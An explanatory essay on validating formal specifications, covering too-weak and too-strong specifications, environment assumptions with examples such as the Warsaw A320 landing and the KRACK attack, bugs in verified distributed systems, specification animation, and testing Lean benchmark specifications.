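# Validating that a formal specification captures what people actually want

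## What is a formal specification, and what would make it the right one?

A formal specification states which behaviours a program may show, in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Engineers write one so that they can prove something about a program instead of only testing it. Verification means showing that the program meets its specification, usually with a tool called a verifier. Validation means checking that the specification describes what people want. A program can pass verification even when its specification would fail validation. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) call this gap a risk now that language models increasingly write both the code and the specification.

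The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with the usual distinction between validation and verification, which dates from 1984. Validation answers the question "am I building the right product?", and verification answers "am I building the product right?" Although Boehm's wording refers to a product, people can ask the validation question about a specification before anyone has written a program.

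### Specifications as sets of behaviours

Surfing Complexity's *Formal specs as sets of behaviors* (2025), a blog post for programmers, defines a specification as the set of all correct behaviours, where a behaviour is a sequence of inputs and outputs. Its example is a counter with three operations: "inc" adds one, "get" returns the current value, and "reset" sets the value back to zero. Three calls to "inc" followed by a "get" that returns 3 form a correct behaviour, while one "inc" followed by a "get" that returns 4 is an incorrect behaviour. Checking a behaviour against the specification means checking whether it belongs to the set.

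Nobody can list this set, because a counter can run forever and there are infinitely many ways to use it. In a specification language, the specifier instead writes rules that generate the set. In TLA+, for example, the specifier describes the permitted starting states and gives a rule for how any correct behaviour may continue. After a call to "get", the only correct continuation is for the counter to return the right number. After the counter has returned an answer, there are three correct continuations, because the user may call any of the three operations.

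For a program that takes one input, produces one output and stops, a behaviour is an input–output pair. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the meaning of a specification for such a program as the set of pairs it admits. For sorting, the standard example, *No More Garbage In* (Zave and Nelson, 2023) specifies three properties: the output list has the same length as the input list, has the same elements, and is in order. These properties don't prescribe a sorting method, so the programmer is free to choose any.

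### What a proof establishes

A program meets its specification when every behaviour it can produce lies in the specified set. MIT course notes express this as an inclusion, traces of code ⊆ traces of spec, where "trace" is another word for behaviour. Tests check the inclusion for the inputs somebody tried. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) points out that a proof covers all possible inputs.

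seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware, and its developers have proved that its C code behaves as its specification requires "and nothing more". They report that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since they finished the proof in 2009. Unverified configurations of the same kernel have had defects in that time. The developers still test the verified code, partly to check whether the programming interface is what they intended, and they describe this as testing the specification. They warn on their page about what the proofs imply that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

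De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that an automatic verifier would never return the message "VERIFIED" for any real-life program. The verified seL4 kernel is a fairly clear counterexample. Their argument about what a programmer would learn from that message has held up better. The programmer would know that the program is provably correct, but not how reliable or safe it is. They added that a proof of consistency has value only if people derived the program and the specification independently. If someone adjusts the specification until the program passes, the proof compares two versions of the same decision.

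A program can provably meet its specification without doing what was asked. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. Amster and colleagues observe that a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The verifier cannot detect the problem because it checks the program only against the specification, not against the original request to sort a list. Amster and colleagues also assembled 182 mismatched pairs of English descriptions and contracts (specifications attached to pieces of code) in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. All 182 contracts pass verification, but the benchmark from which the pairs were taken requires this, so the figure is not an estimate of how often real specifications go wrong. In 62 of the pairs, only the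 English had been altered, so the verification result could not have changed.

### Two requests about lists

The first of Lahiri's two examples is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates", applied to [1,2,3,2,4]. One person wants to keep a single copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4]. Another wants to remove every number that appears more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. A typical language model generates code for the first reading, with no indication that the request is ambiguous.

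A specification can settle the choice. For the reader who wants repeated numbers gone, Lahiri writes two conditions: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. These conditions forbid [1,2,3,4] and allow [1,3,4]. They also allow [4,3,1], since neither condition concerns order. They even allow [1,1,3,4], since neither limits how often a number may appear in the result, so a program for removing duplicates could add some and still meet the specification.

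The other request is for the common elements of two lists. Lahiri takes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 generated, with two clauses:

- if x is in the result, then x is in both input lists;
- no element appears twice in the result.

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", but the empty list satisfies it for any inputs, because the first clause limits what the result may contain without requiring it to contain anything. Replacing the one-way implication with a two-way one fixes this, so that x is in the result *if and only if* x is in both input lists. For [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the repaired specification allows only [2,3] and [3,2], and whether [3,2] is acceptable depends on the person who asked.

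### Too weak and too strong

A specification is right when it allows exactly the behaviours that people want. It is too weak if it allows a behaviour they don't want, and too strong if it forbids one they do want.

The one-way specification of common elements is too weak. Dai and colleagues give an example of one that is too strong but not too weak. The task is to find the largest position at which a number in a list is smaller than the number before it, or return −1 if there is no such position. One candidate formula requires the result to be the largest such position but omits the −1 case. For the list [1,2,3], which has no such position, the formula rejects every answer, including the correct −1. A specification can also be both too strong and too weak. If the person who said "remove duplicates" wanted one copy of each number, Lahiri's two conditions reject the correct result, [1,2,3,4],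 and allow the incorrect [1,3,4].

The two faults have different consequences. Let P be the set of behaviours that the program can produce. Verification shows that P ⊆ A. If the specification is not too weak, then A ⊆ W, so P ⊆ W and the program does nothing unwanted. This inference still holds if the specification is too strong, but the program may lack something people wanted, as with a counter specification that does not allow "reset", or there may be no program that can meet the specification. If there is none, the programmer's failure to write one is a warning. If the specification is too weak, P ⊆ W no longer follows, and the programmer gets no such warning, because more programs pass when the specification allows more behaviours.

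Authors use the words "sound" and "complete" for these conditions in opposite senses. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid implementations and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. Dai and colleagues define the terms the other way round. So do Barr, Harman and colleagues in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, though they apply them to procedures for judging test results.

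| Condition | Lahiri | Dai and colleagues; Barr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Not too weak (A ⊆ W) | complete | sound |
| Not too strong (W ⊆ A) | sound | complete |

The one-way specification of common elements is therefore "sound but incomplete" in Lahiri's vocabulary and "complete but unsound" in that of Dai and colleagues.

### Comprehensibility, accuracy and the oracle

A specification can fail to capture W in more than one way. In *Validation of Formal Models*, Zave and Nelson relate three things: the real world, the ideas in people's heads, and the formal text. Comprehensibility is whether the formal text means what the people working with it think it means. Accuracy is whether the ideas and the formal text are faithful to the real world, either as it is or as it should be.

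The reviewers who called the one-way specification strong probably made a mistake of comprehensibility by reading "everything in the result is common to both lists" as if it also said that everything common is in the result. A mistake of accuracy can occur even when everyone understands the formula. Suppose a company uses the repaired specification on two lists of names to find which customers two of its shops share. If two different customers have the same name, the specification is wrong about the world, because the specifier has relied on a false environment assumption (a statement about the world outside the program).

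To judge accuracy, people must also know what each formal term refers to in the world. Zave and Nelson call the informal rule for recognising this a designation. In a toy example from their 2023 lecture, the formal model states that a layer cake has more than one layer (layers > 1). A poor designation describes a layer as a distinct horizontal stratum within the cake, which would seem to count a band of icing. Their better one describes it as a stratum *of cake* within the entire pastry. A single sponge with icing on top might satisfy the formula under the poor designation, but it does not satisfy the same formula under the better one.

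In software testing, the person or thing that decides whether a given behaviour is the wanted one is called an oracle, a term that dates to William Howden's work in 1978. Barr and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that accepts or rejects what a system does in response to its inputs, though it may have no answer for some cases. They also define a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but add that it can be known only in the most trivial cases. In practice the oracle is a person, a reference program that people already trust, or a set of examples with known answers. The reference program and the examples help only if they are right, and Barr and colleagues write that when no automatic oracle is adequate, the final source of the information is a human being. Lahiri goes further for specifications and recognises no oracle for their correctness other than the user.

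An oracle of any of these kinds judges one behaviour at a time, while A and W are usually infinite. A single disagreement shows that the specification is not right. For example, asking the user about [1,1,3,4] exposes the fault in the "remove duplicates" conditions. Agreement is much weaker evidence, since those conditions give the expected verdict on [1,2,3,4] and [1,3,4], and a specifier who checked only those two would have missed the fault.

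### Why no formal procedure can make the comparison

In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) states that there is "no algorithmic way" to ensure that a specification matches the user's intent (A = W), because the intent is informal and the specification is formal. Dai and colleagues agree, arguing that only the user knows W.

A formal procedure can compare two things only if both are in formal notation. The specification A already is, but the wish W is not, so somebody has to write it down as a formula, W′. A solver may then be able to prove that A = W′. But W′ is a second specification, and whether W′ = W is the question we started with. Writing a third formula to check the second only raises the same question again. At some point a person has to look at a formal text, or at behaviours it allows, and judge whether this is what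 people want.

De Millo and colleagues argued in 1979 that because the requirement is informal and the program is formal, the transition between them "must necessarily be informal". They thought this was self-evident and were dismayed to find it controversial, though they stated explicitly that they did not object to verification on this ground. In one of their epigraphs, the logician J. Barkley Rosser raises the same difficulty for anyone who offers a precise definition to match a vague intuition: "How do you intend to show that they are the same?"

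The argument rules out a proof that A = W, but there can still be evidence about whether it holds. If two people formalise the same request separately and a solver shows that their formulas are not equivalent, at least one formula fails to capture the wish. A language model can also assess whether a formula matches the English request, though its judgement is fallible. Zave and Nelson hold that validation must be at least partly informal, but that formal analysis can assist it greatly.

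The set W of intended behaviours may not be settled when a user makes a request, although the notation suggests that it is. Dai and colleagues assume that W is always definite, and that where the text is ambiguous, the user has one reading in mind, which seems too generous to users. Someone who asks for the common elements of [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] may never have considered whether the answer should be [2] or [2,2]. If they would be happy with either, both belong to W and there is no problem. If they would prefer one after seeing both, W was not settled when they made the request, and they settle part of it by answering the specifier's question.

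## How can a program that meets its specification still do the wrong thing?

People who buy a lift controller want the lift to come to their floor. The controller only sends signals to a motor, so its specification can constrain only those signals. Whether the lift arrives also depends on the motor, the brake and the shaft. The program can therefore send exactly the specified signals while the lift still takes its passengers to the wrong place.

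Software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out a framework for reasoning about this problem. Zave traces it to a joint 1992 paper, which started from ideas Jackson had developed over many years.

### The environment and the machine

In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) calls a computer together with its program the "machine". The environment is the part of the world that the machine interacts with and where people judge the machine's effects. For a lift controller, it includes the floors, the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers.

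The machine and the environment interact only through what Jackson calls shared phenomena, the events and states that belong to both. Switching on the motor is a shared event that the machine controls. The state of a sensor in the shaft is also shared, because it sets a bit in the machine's memory, but the environment controls it. The height of the car and the departure of a passenger tired of waiting are not shared, so the machine can detect or affect them only indirectly, if at all.

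The framework has three kinds of statement:

- The requirement, R, is a condition that people want to hold in the environment. For example, the lift should come to a floor after somebody presses the button there.
- The environment assumptions, E, are statements about the environment that engineers take to be true whatever the machine does.
- The specification, S, is a condition on the shared phenomena that the machine has to bring about.

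The specification is adequate if R follows logically from E and S together, written E, S ⊢ R. Jackson insists that it must follow with no further knowledge of the environment, so any fact used in the argument has to appear in E, where somebody can check it. E also has to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, because traffic patterns and people's habits may change in response to a new system, and an assumption that was true before can become false. If E is true and R covers everything people want, E, S ⊢ R guarantees that S is not too weak.

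If all three statements are in formal notation, engineers can prove that E, S ⊢ R. The proof is about the specification and needs no program. In *What are requirements?*, Easterbrook (2004) distinguishes this proof from two questions that he regards as always subjective: whether the engineers have found all the relevant requirements, and whether they have understood the relevant properties of the environment. People still have to use their judgement after R and E are written down, but they can then judge statements about lifts and passengers, which they probably know more about than motor signals.

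Some requirements have no adequate specification. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Conventional lift equipment cannot detect who pressed which button or who has left, so no program can meet this requirement. The customer has to install other equipment or give up the requirement.

### Stopping a lift at a floor

Jackson's main example is a lift car that has to rise to a floor and stop there. He lists four assumptions about the equipment:

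- If the motor is switched on with its polarity set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The car can move only vertically, from one floor to the next.
- The sensor at a floor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inches above it.
- If the motor is switched off while the car is rising, the car halts after another 8 inches.

The specification requires the machine to set the polarity to "up", switch on the motor, wait until the sensor at the right floor comes on, and then switch off the motor. Since the car arrives from below, the sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The machine then switches off the motor, and the car rises another 8 inches and halts at −8.25 + 8 = −0.25, a quarter of an inch below the floor. If passengers accept a step of that size, then E and S entail R.

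Now suppose the brake is worn and the car runs on for 10 inches. It halts at −8.25 + 10 = +1.75 inches, so passengers face a step and the requirement R is not met. The machine still satisfies S because it sent every signal at the right moment, and the proof that the code meets S is still valid. Testing the controller against S would not reveal the problem either, since S does not include the stopping distance. The argument from E and S to R is also still valid, but E is false.

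A false assumption is one of three faults that can spoil the result when a program meets its specification:

- **False assumption:** E is not true of the environment, so R can fail although S holds.
- **Weak requirement:** R holds, but people wanted more than R.
- **Gap in the specification:** E and S together do not entail R, so R can fail although both E and S hold.

### What the terms refer to

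To check an assumption, people need designations for its terms, like the one for a layer of cake. Jackson advises engineers to designate only things that people can recognise reliably, and warns that an everyday noun may not name such a thing.

Jackson's example is the word "flight" in a system for managing airline services. Two engineers can agree on a formula about flights and mean different things by it if they disagree about whether a cancelled flight is a flight, whether one flight can consist of two legs with different planes, or whether two planes can fly the same busy shuttle flight at the same time. Jackson instead designates planes, take-offs and landings, which are easier to tell apart. He then defines a "trip" as a take-off together with the next landing of the same plane. This definition is only an abbreviation, since anyone can rewrite a statement about trips as one about planes,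 take-offs and landings.

Confusing a definition with a designation can hide an assumption. A warehouse system's specification might define "expected stock" as recorded deliveries minus recorded withdrawals, and use "stock" to designate the number of items actually in the building. The two are equal only if nobody steals anything and nothing evaporates. A program that prints the first number under the heading "stock" relies on that assumption, perhaps without anyone noticing.

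Jackson finds a serious case of this kind in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. The control panel indicated that a certain valve was shut when it was open, which contributed to the accident. He writes the requirement as

IndicateValveShut(v, t) ⇔ ValveShut(v, t),

which means that at any time t the indicator for valve v shows "shut" if and only if the valve is shut. The indicator really showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson argues that the lack of a clear designation for ValveShut made this mistake easy. If "shut" describes the setting of the electromagnet, the indicator satisfies the formula. If it describes the valve itself, the indicator satisfies the formula only on the assumption that the valve always follows its electromagnet, and at Three Mile Island it did not. A designation would not have supplied a better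 sensor, but it would have shown the engineers that they needed either a better sensor or this assumption.

### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, and two of the 70 people on board died. Jackson turned the accident into an example that textbooks and courses still use. It concerns reverse thrust, which directs the engines' thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. Reverse thrust is dangerous in the air, so the control system has to prevent it there. Easterbrook writes out the example as follows:

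- R: reverse thrust is enabled when the aircraft is moving on the runway, and disabled at all other times.
- S: reverse thrust is enabled if and only if the wheel sensors are producing pulses.
- E₁: the sensors produce pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- E₂: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

R follows from S, E₁ and E₂ by replacing each condition with its equivalent. But E₂ is false when an aircraft aquaplanes, because the tyres slide on a film of water and the wheels may not turn. The course slides *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) give this as the reason for the crash.

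In that situation the specification is too strong because it forbids the response people want, and too weak because it allows the one they don't. Rewriting S would not help while the machine has only the wheel sensors, because it receives no pulses either in flight or during aquaplaning, and people want opposite responses in the two cases. As with the lift passenger who gets out early, the machine needs more information from its environment.

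Jackson's version simplifies the accident by leaving out some of the information the real aircraft had. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), reverse thrust required compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gears, whether or not the wheels were turning. The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that help slow the aircraft, required either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both gears. The wheel brakes had a separate condition based on wheel speed.

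The right landing gear touched down 770 metres from the start of the runway, and the left one nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers began to work only then, with 1,275 metres of runway left, and the brakes about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

The false assumption about reverse thrust was therefore closer to "both shock absorbers are compressed if and only if the aircraft is on the runway". It also raises a question of designation, namely whether an aircraft is "on the runway" when one landing gear has touched down and the other is still in the air. It was not on the runway according to the condition built into the control system, but the pilot evidently thought it was, because he tried to brake as soon as the right gear touched.

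Jackson's general point still holds after the correction, but the accident had several other causes. The crew had been warned of wind shear and, following the flight manual, approached faster than usual. There was a strong tailwind, heavy rain and a layer of water on the runway. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde is rightly cautious, writing that the accident "might have resulted" from a wrong assumption about the wheels.

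Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a car that releases its handbrake automatically when the driver wants to drive off. The machine cannot sense what the driver wants, so the engineers assume that a driver who wants to drive off presses the accelerator, and that the engine speeds up if and only if somebody presses the accelerator. They therefore specify that the machine must release the handbrake when the engine speeds up. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning comes on, so the car may release its handbrake while the driver wants to stay put.

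To find such cases, van Lamsweerde negates each assumption and looks for circumstances that would make the negation true. This works only if somebody thinks of the relevant circumstance, such as the air conditioning, and it is harder to say whether anyone could list them all.

### Requirements that ask for too little

Godfrey and colleagues also discuss a level crossing. The requirement is that the gate must be down whenever a train is in the crossing. The specification is that the machine lowers the gate when an approaching train is 200 metres away. The argument that this meets the requirement assumes that the gate comes down within 10 seconds and that trains take longer than 10 seconds to cover the 200 metres, which means they travel at less than 72 km/h.

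The second assumption matters because a train travelling at 100 km/h would reach the crossing in 7.2 seconds, before the gate was down. But even if every train is slow enough for R to hold, a car may still be standing on the tracks when the gate comes down. R does not prevent this because it concerns only the train and the gate. Godfrey and colleagues raise this problem when they ask whether cars and pedestrians have enough time to clear the crossing.

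They list three remedies when an argument from E and S to R fails: strengthen the specification, assume more about the environment, or weaken the requirement. The last two can complete the proof without making the crossing safer. Adding "trains are slow" to E helps only if the trains really are slow, perhaps because the railway enforces a speed limit.

A weak requirement also explains how an attack on Wi-Fi was possible despite a proof of security. WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017, has two parts. In the first, a device and an access point exchange four messages, known as the four-way handshake, to confirm each other's identity and agree on a fresh key. In the second, they use the key to encrypt their data. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) reports that both parts had security proofs, including one showing that the key from the handshake stays secret.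 For over a decade, the only known attack on the handshake was guessing the password.

Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens then found an attack, which they called KRACK. After the third message of the handshake, the device installs the key and starts numbering the packets it sends. It must never use the same number twice with the same key. If the access point receives no reply to the third message, it sends the message again. An attacker within radio range can force this by blocking the reply. The device then installs the same key again and restarts the numbering.

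From then on, the device encrypts new packets with combinations of key and number it has already used. Each combination produces a fixed stream of bits, which the device mixes with the packet to hide its content. An attacker who knows what one packet contains can work out the stream and use it to read another packet encrypted with the same combination.

In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green asked how the KRACK attack was possible despite a formal proof. The proof established that the handshake keeps the key secret, and the attack does not contradict it because the attacker never learns the key. But people wanted their data to stay secret, which the proof did not establish. *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, a blog post by the formal verification company Galois, explains that the original proofs deliberately left out the behaviour in which the attack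 occurs.

The same attack exploits a false assumption in the encryption part, whose security depends on packet numbers not repeating. The handshake, which belongs to the encryption's environment, can make them repeat. Galois also places the weakness in the WPA2 standard itself, so a device could follow the standard and still be open to attack. The company writes that such failures surprise readers partly because researchers are tempted to announce that they have "proved this protocol secure" when their theorem covers much less.

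### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

KRACK is a single dramatic case. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked more systematically for failures in systems that had been proved correct. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes in which several servers keep copies of the same data and must stay consistent when servers crash or the network loses messages. They read the code, specifications and documentation, and ran tests that reordered and duplicated network packets and interrupted writes to disk. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They reported all the bugs except two that the developers had already fixed.

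They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Shim layer (code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk) | 11 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Distributed protocols (the verified rules by which the servers coordinate) | 0 |

Most of the shim-layer bugs result from false assumptions about the verified code's environment, which includes the network, the disk and the operating system. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers communicated through UDP, which can deliver a packet twice or not at all. When an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again and could overwrite a newer one. As a result, one user could see the reply to a message but not the message itself. Chapar's developers correctly answered that their guarantee holds if the network has the properties they had stated, but UDP does not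 have those properties.

The proof also assumed that Verdi's servers would have enough memory, and did not cover how much their code would need. When one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory and crashed the server that was helping it catch up.

IronFleet's specification had the clearest gap. A client that receives no answer may send its request again, and applications generally expect the system to carry out the request only once. IronFleet's program discarded duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved that, under this specification, IronFleet's example counter could reach any value after a single operation.

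The developers confirmed that the specification lacked the guarantee but did not accept that this was a bug. They already knew it was missing and did not consider it part of the consistency property they had set out to prove. They added a comment to the code to clarify this. Whether there is a gap therefore depends on R. For an application that relies on each request taking effect once, E and S do not entail R.

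The other specification bug was in a sample program for Chapar, in which one user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". Any user who sees the post should also be able to see the photo. The program tested whether the post was there, then checked the post again instead of the photo. The second check was vacuous, meaning it could not fail, and the developers agreed to correct it.

The three bugs in verification tools fall outside these groups because they make it uncertain whether a program meets its specification. In one, IronFleet's build tool failed to detect the prover's crash message and so reported success for any program.

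Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which is good evidence for verification, especially since they searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for such bugs. In one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs among the 555 they sampled. They warn against comparing the totals directly because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users.

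The table is weaker evidence about how often each kind of fault occurs. It covers only three systems, and the study's methods were probably better at finding bugs in the shim layer. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made a server crash or hang, which a test can detect. Neither specification bug made the existing servers misbehave. Someone can notice such a bug only by knowing what the specification should have required, so the study may well have missed others.

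## What does running a specification show?

Specifiers can run a specification to look for bugs in it, like the two that Fonseca and colleagues reported. A tool computes behaviours that the specification allows, and somebody compares them with what people want.

### Animation

The University of Iowa's *Assessing Z Specifications*, a set of course notes, describes animation as executing a specification directly to observe its effect. ProB, an animator developed at the university in Düsseldorf, does this for specifications that consist of a state and a set of operations. The user and the tool go through these steps:

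1. ProB computes the starting states that the specification allows, and the user chooses one.
2. ProB lists the enabled operations, which are those whose conditions hold in the current state.
3. The user takes one of them, and ProB displays the resulting state.
4. Somebody who knows what should happen judges the new state and the new list, and the user goes back to step 2.

Suppose a lift specification has two variables, the floor (0, 1 or 2) and the door (open or closed). "Up" is available below floor 2, "down" above floor 0, "open" when the door is closed, and "close" when it is open. The lift starts at floor 0 with the door closed, so the user can choose "up" or "open". After the user chooses "open", the available actions are "close" and "up". A lift engineer who sees this should object that the car must not leave with its door open. The specification is too weak, and the specifier can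 repair it by adding "the door is closed" to the conditions for "up" and "down".

An action missing from the list of possible actions can show that a specification is too strong. If a lift's specification allowed the door to open only at floor 0, the list at floor 1 would not contain "open", and passengers could never get out there.

The person watching supplies the expected outcome and doesn't have to read any formulas. This matters because, according to *Validation Obligations* (2021), validation requires evidence that convinces the people with a stake in the system. The engineer in the example knows about lifts and doors, and the animation lets them use that knowledge to judge the formal text.

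The engineer can judge only the states that somebody visits. A user who never opened the door would not have seen the fault in the lift specification. Even this small lift has at least two enabled operations in every state, so there are at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to take ten steps. The displayed list of possible next steps may also be incomplete. In ProB's *Tutorial Animation Tips*, a lift has an operation that jumps to any floor from 0 to 99, but the tool displays only 10 of the 100 possibilities, and a button indicates that it has not computed them all.

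ProB can also run a chosen number of operations at random, which leads to states the user might not have thought of. In *Animation, Verification and Visualisation of Prolog Transition Systems with ProB*, Gruteser, Leuschel and colleagues (2026) describe newer features for models written in the programming language Prolog, including simulations that produce statistics and more reliable replay of recorded runs. They used these to compare strategies for games such as Connect Four. Random runs reach more states, but somebody still has to recognise the wrong ones, and few people will look carefully at thousands.

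### Running a specification that contains no algorithm

A specification usually states the conditions a result must meet, but not how to compute it. The integer square root of n, for example, is the natural number r for which r² ≤ n < (r + 1)². A tool can still run this specification by generating candidates and testing each one. For n = 20, it rejects 0, 1, 2 and 3, because 20 is not less than 1, 4, 9 or 16. It accepts 4, because 16 ≤ 20 < 25.

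A constraint solver can reach the same answer with less searching by using the conditions to rule out many candidates at once. From r² ≤ 20 it can infer that r is at most 4, and from 20 < (r + 1)² that r is at least 4, which leaves only 4. ProB relies on this technique. *Concurrent Development of Model and Implementation* (2011) explains that ProB finds the set of states that can follow the current one, even if an operation allows several outcomes.

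A search is certain to end only if there are finitely many candidates, so the specifier often has to set bounds on the values. The run then provides no evidence about values outside those bounds. Even small bounds can leave many cases. In an example from the Iowa notes, a relation on a five-item set can include or exclude each of 25 ordered pairs, so there are 2²⁵ possible relations, or more than 33 million.

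### Should specifications be executable?

Ian Hayes and Cliff Jones argued in *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable* (1989) that specifiers should avoid executable specifications. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, reduced their case to four arguments:

- Specifiers should be free to use any notation that expresses what they want, and a language in which everything can run is bound to be less expressive.
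- Running a specification checks individual cases, while a proof can establish a general property.
- An executable specification may produce one particular result where several would do, and programmers may copy its algorithm even if a better one exists.
- It is easier to verify a program against a more abstract specification.

Fuchs answered mainly by making Hayes and Jones's own examples executable. Their specification of sorting requires the result to be a permutation of the input and to be in order. Fuchs wrote these two conditions in a logic language, which can generate permutations until it finds one in order. This is a very slow way to sort (ten numbers have 3,628,800 permutations), but the specifier did not have to choose a sorting algorithm. When records have equal keys, more than one order is correct, and the same specification returns each of them, which answers part of the third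 argument.

The greatest common divisor was harder. Hayes and Jones define it as a common divisor of I and J such that no natural number is a larger common divisor. A search through all natural numbers would never end, so Fuchs limited it to numbers up to I, reasoning that the largest divisor of a number is the number itself. This is false for zero, which every positive number divides. If zero counts as a natural number, then when I is 0 and J is 5, the greatest common divisor is 5, but Fuchs's search stops at 0 and finds nothing. The bound makes the specification too strong for that input. Hayes and Jones had warned that a suitable bound may be hard to find. Fuchs replied that an educated guess can always make the search end, which is true, but a guess that is too low excludes correct answers.

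Hayes and Jones also specified an approximate square root by requiring that it lie within 0.01 of a real number whose square is x. Fuchs did not make this specification executable. He objected that it doesn't describe how to find the root, and argued that a specification of something people will build ought to be constructive. But that requirement restricts what specifiers may write, and Hayes and Jones were complaining about such restrictions.

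Fuchs seems to have been right about practice, because many specifications can run without becoming programs, and tools have improved since he wrote. *Agile Specifications* (2009) reports that two decades of advances may have made it possible to run the kind of specification that Hayes and Jones thought infeasible to run. Fuchs also made a good point that people can hardly judge a user interface without trying it. Hayes and Jones were right that some useful specifications do not run as written, and that running one checks only individual cases. Fuchs agreed about individual cases, writing that nobody can predict a system's general behaviour from a finite number of tests.

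### Accepting right outputs and rejecting altered ones

A specifier does not need to generate outputs from a specification in order to test it. It is often easier to supply an input and an output and check whether the specification accepts the pair. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, use three checks for each example:

- The specification covers the input.
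- It accepts the expected output. If it doesn't, it is too strong.
- It rejects every other output. If it doesn't, it is too weak, provided that only one output is right.

There are usually infinitely many other outputs, so a tool tries a sample. Feng and colleagues generate some at random and make others by slightly altering the expected output, for example by adding a small amount to a number or inserting or deleting a list element.

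Suppose some friends want to split a bill into whole cents as evenly as possible, and don't mind who pays an extra cent. A draft specification has two clauses: the shares add up to the bill, and no two shares differ by more than one cent. For a bill of 100 cents and three people, the expected output is [34, 33, 33], which the draft accepts. A single edit to this list can produce 14 different lists: 6 by changing one share by a cent, 2 by deleting a share, 2 by swapping two shares and 4 by inserting a zero.

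The draft rejects the first 6 altered outputs and the 2 deletions because the shares no longer add up to 100. It rejects the 4 insertions because 0 and 34 are too far apart. It correctly accepts the 2 swaps, [33, 34, 33] and [33, 33, 34], because the friends would be happy with either. The draft therefore rejects 12 of the 14 altered outputs, or 86%.

The specification is still bad because it leaves out the number of people, so it allows [100] and [25, 25, 25, 25] for three friends. The test missed these lists because neither is a small alteration of [34, 33, 33]. A bill of 3 cents exposes the fault. Inserting a zero into the expected output, [1, 1, 1], gives lists such as [0, 1, 1, 1], which the specification accepts because the shares add up to 3 and no two differ by more than a cent. Adding a third clause, that there are as many shares as people, fixes the draft.

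| Specification and bill | Altered outputs | Rejected | Accepted, and right | Accepted, but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, 100 cents | 14 | 12 (86%) | 2 | 0 |
| Draft, 3 cents | 11 | 7 (64%) | 0 | 4 |
| Repaired, both bills | 25 | 23 (92%) | 2 | 0 |

The percentage means little until someone examines the accepted outputs. The repaired specification is correct but scores 92%. Reaching 100% would require a rule about who pays the extra cent, which would make the specification too strong. The score also depends on which inputs and alterations the tester chose.

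### Errors in published Lean specifications

Feng and colleagues tried these checks on specifications in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. They used property-based testing, in which a tool generates many values and looks for one that violates a stated property. They tested VERINA and CLEVER, two sets of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well AI systems produce verified code. Both include reference specifications. *Verina* (2025) describes its 189 tasks as manually curated, with extensive test suites.

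Feng and Sergey (2026), in a *Proofs and Intuitions* blog post about the work, report that the method flagged 13 of 188 specifications in VERINA and 18 of 104 in CLEVER. (CLEVER has more, but only 104 converted cleanly to the form that the tool needed.) This is 31 of 292, or about 11%, with rates of 7% in VERINA and 17% in CLEVER. Feng and Sergey describe all 31 as too weak, but the paper classifies only 16 of the 18 CLEVER cases that way. Of the other two, one is a specification that may be incorrect in some other way, and one is an error in a reference program. The developers of CLEVER acknowledged all 18 cases, and the developers of VERINA have corrected nearly all of theirs.

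One VERINA task is to find the last position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if the number is absent. The specification requires that if the result is at least 0, the element at that position equals the number and no later element does. For an empty list and the number 0, the right answer is −1, but the specification also accepts 0. An empty list has no element at position 0, so Lean supplies a default value, which is 0 and therefore equals the number. The specification also accepts −2, because it has no clause about results below −1.

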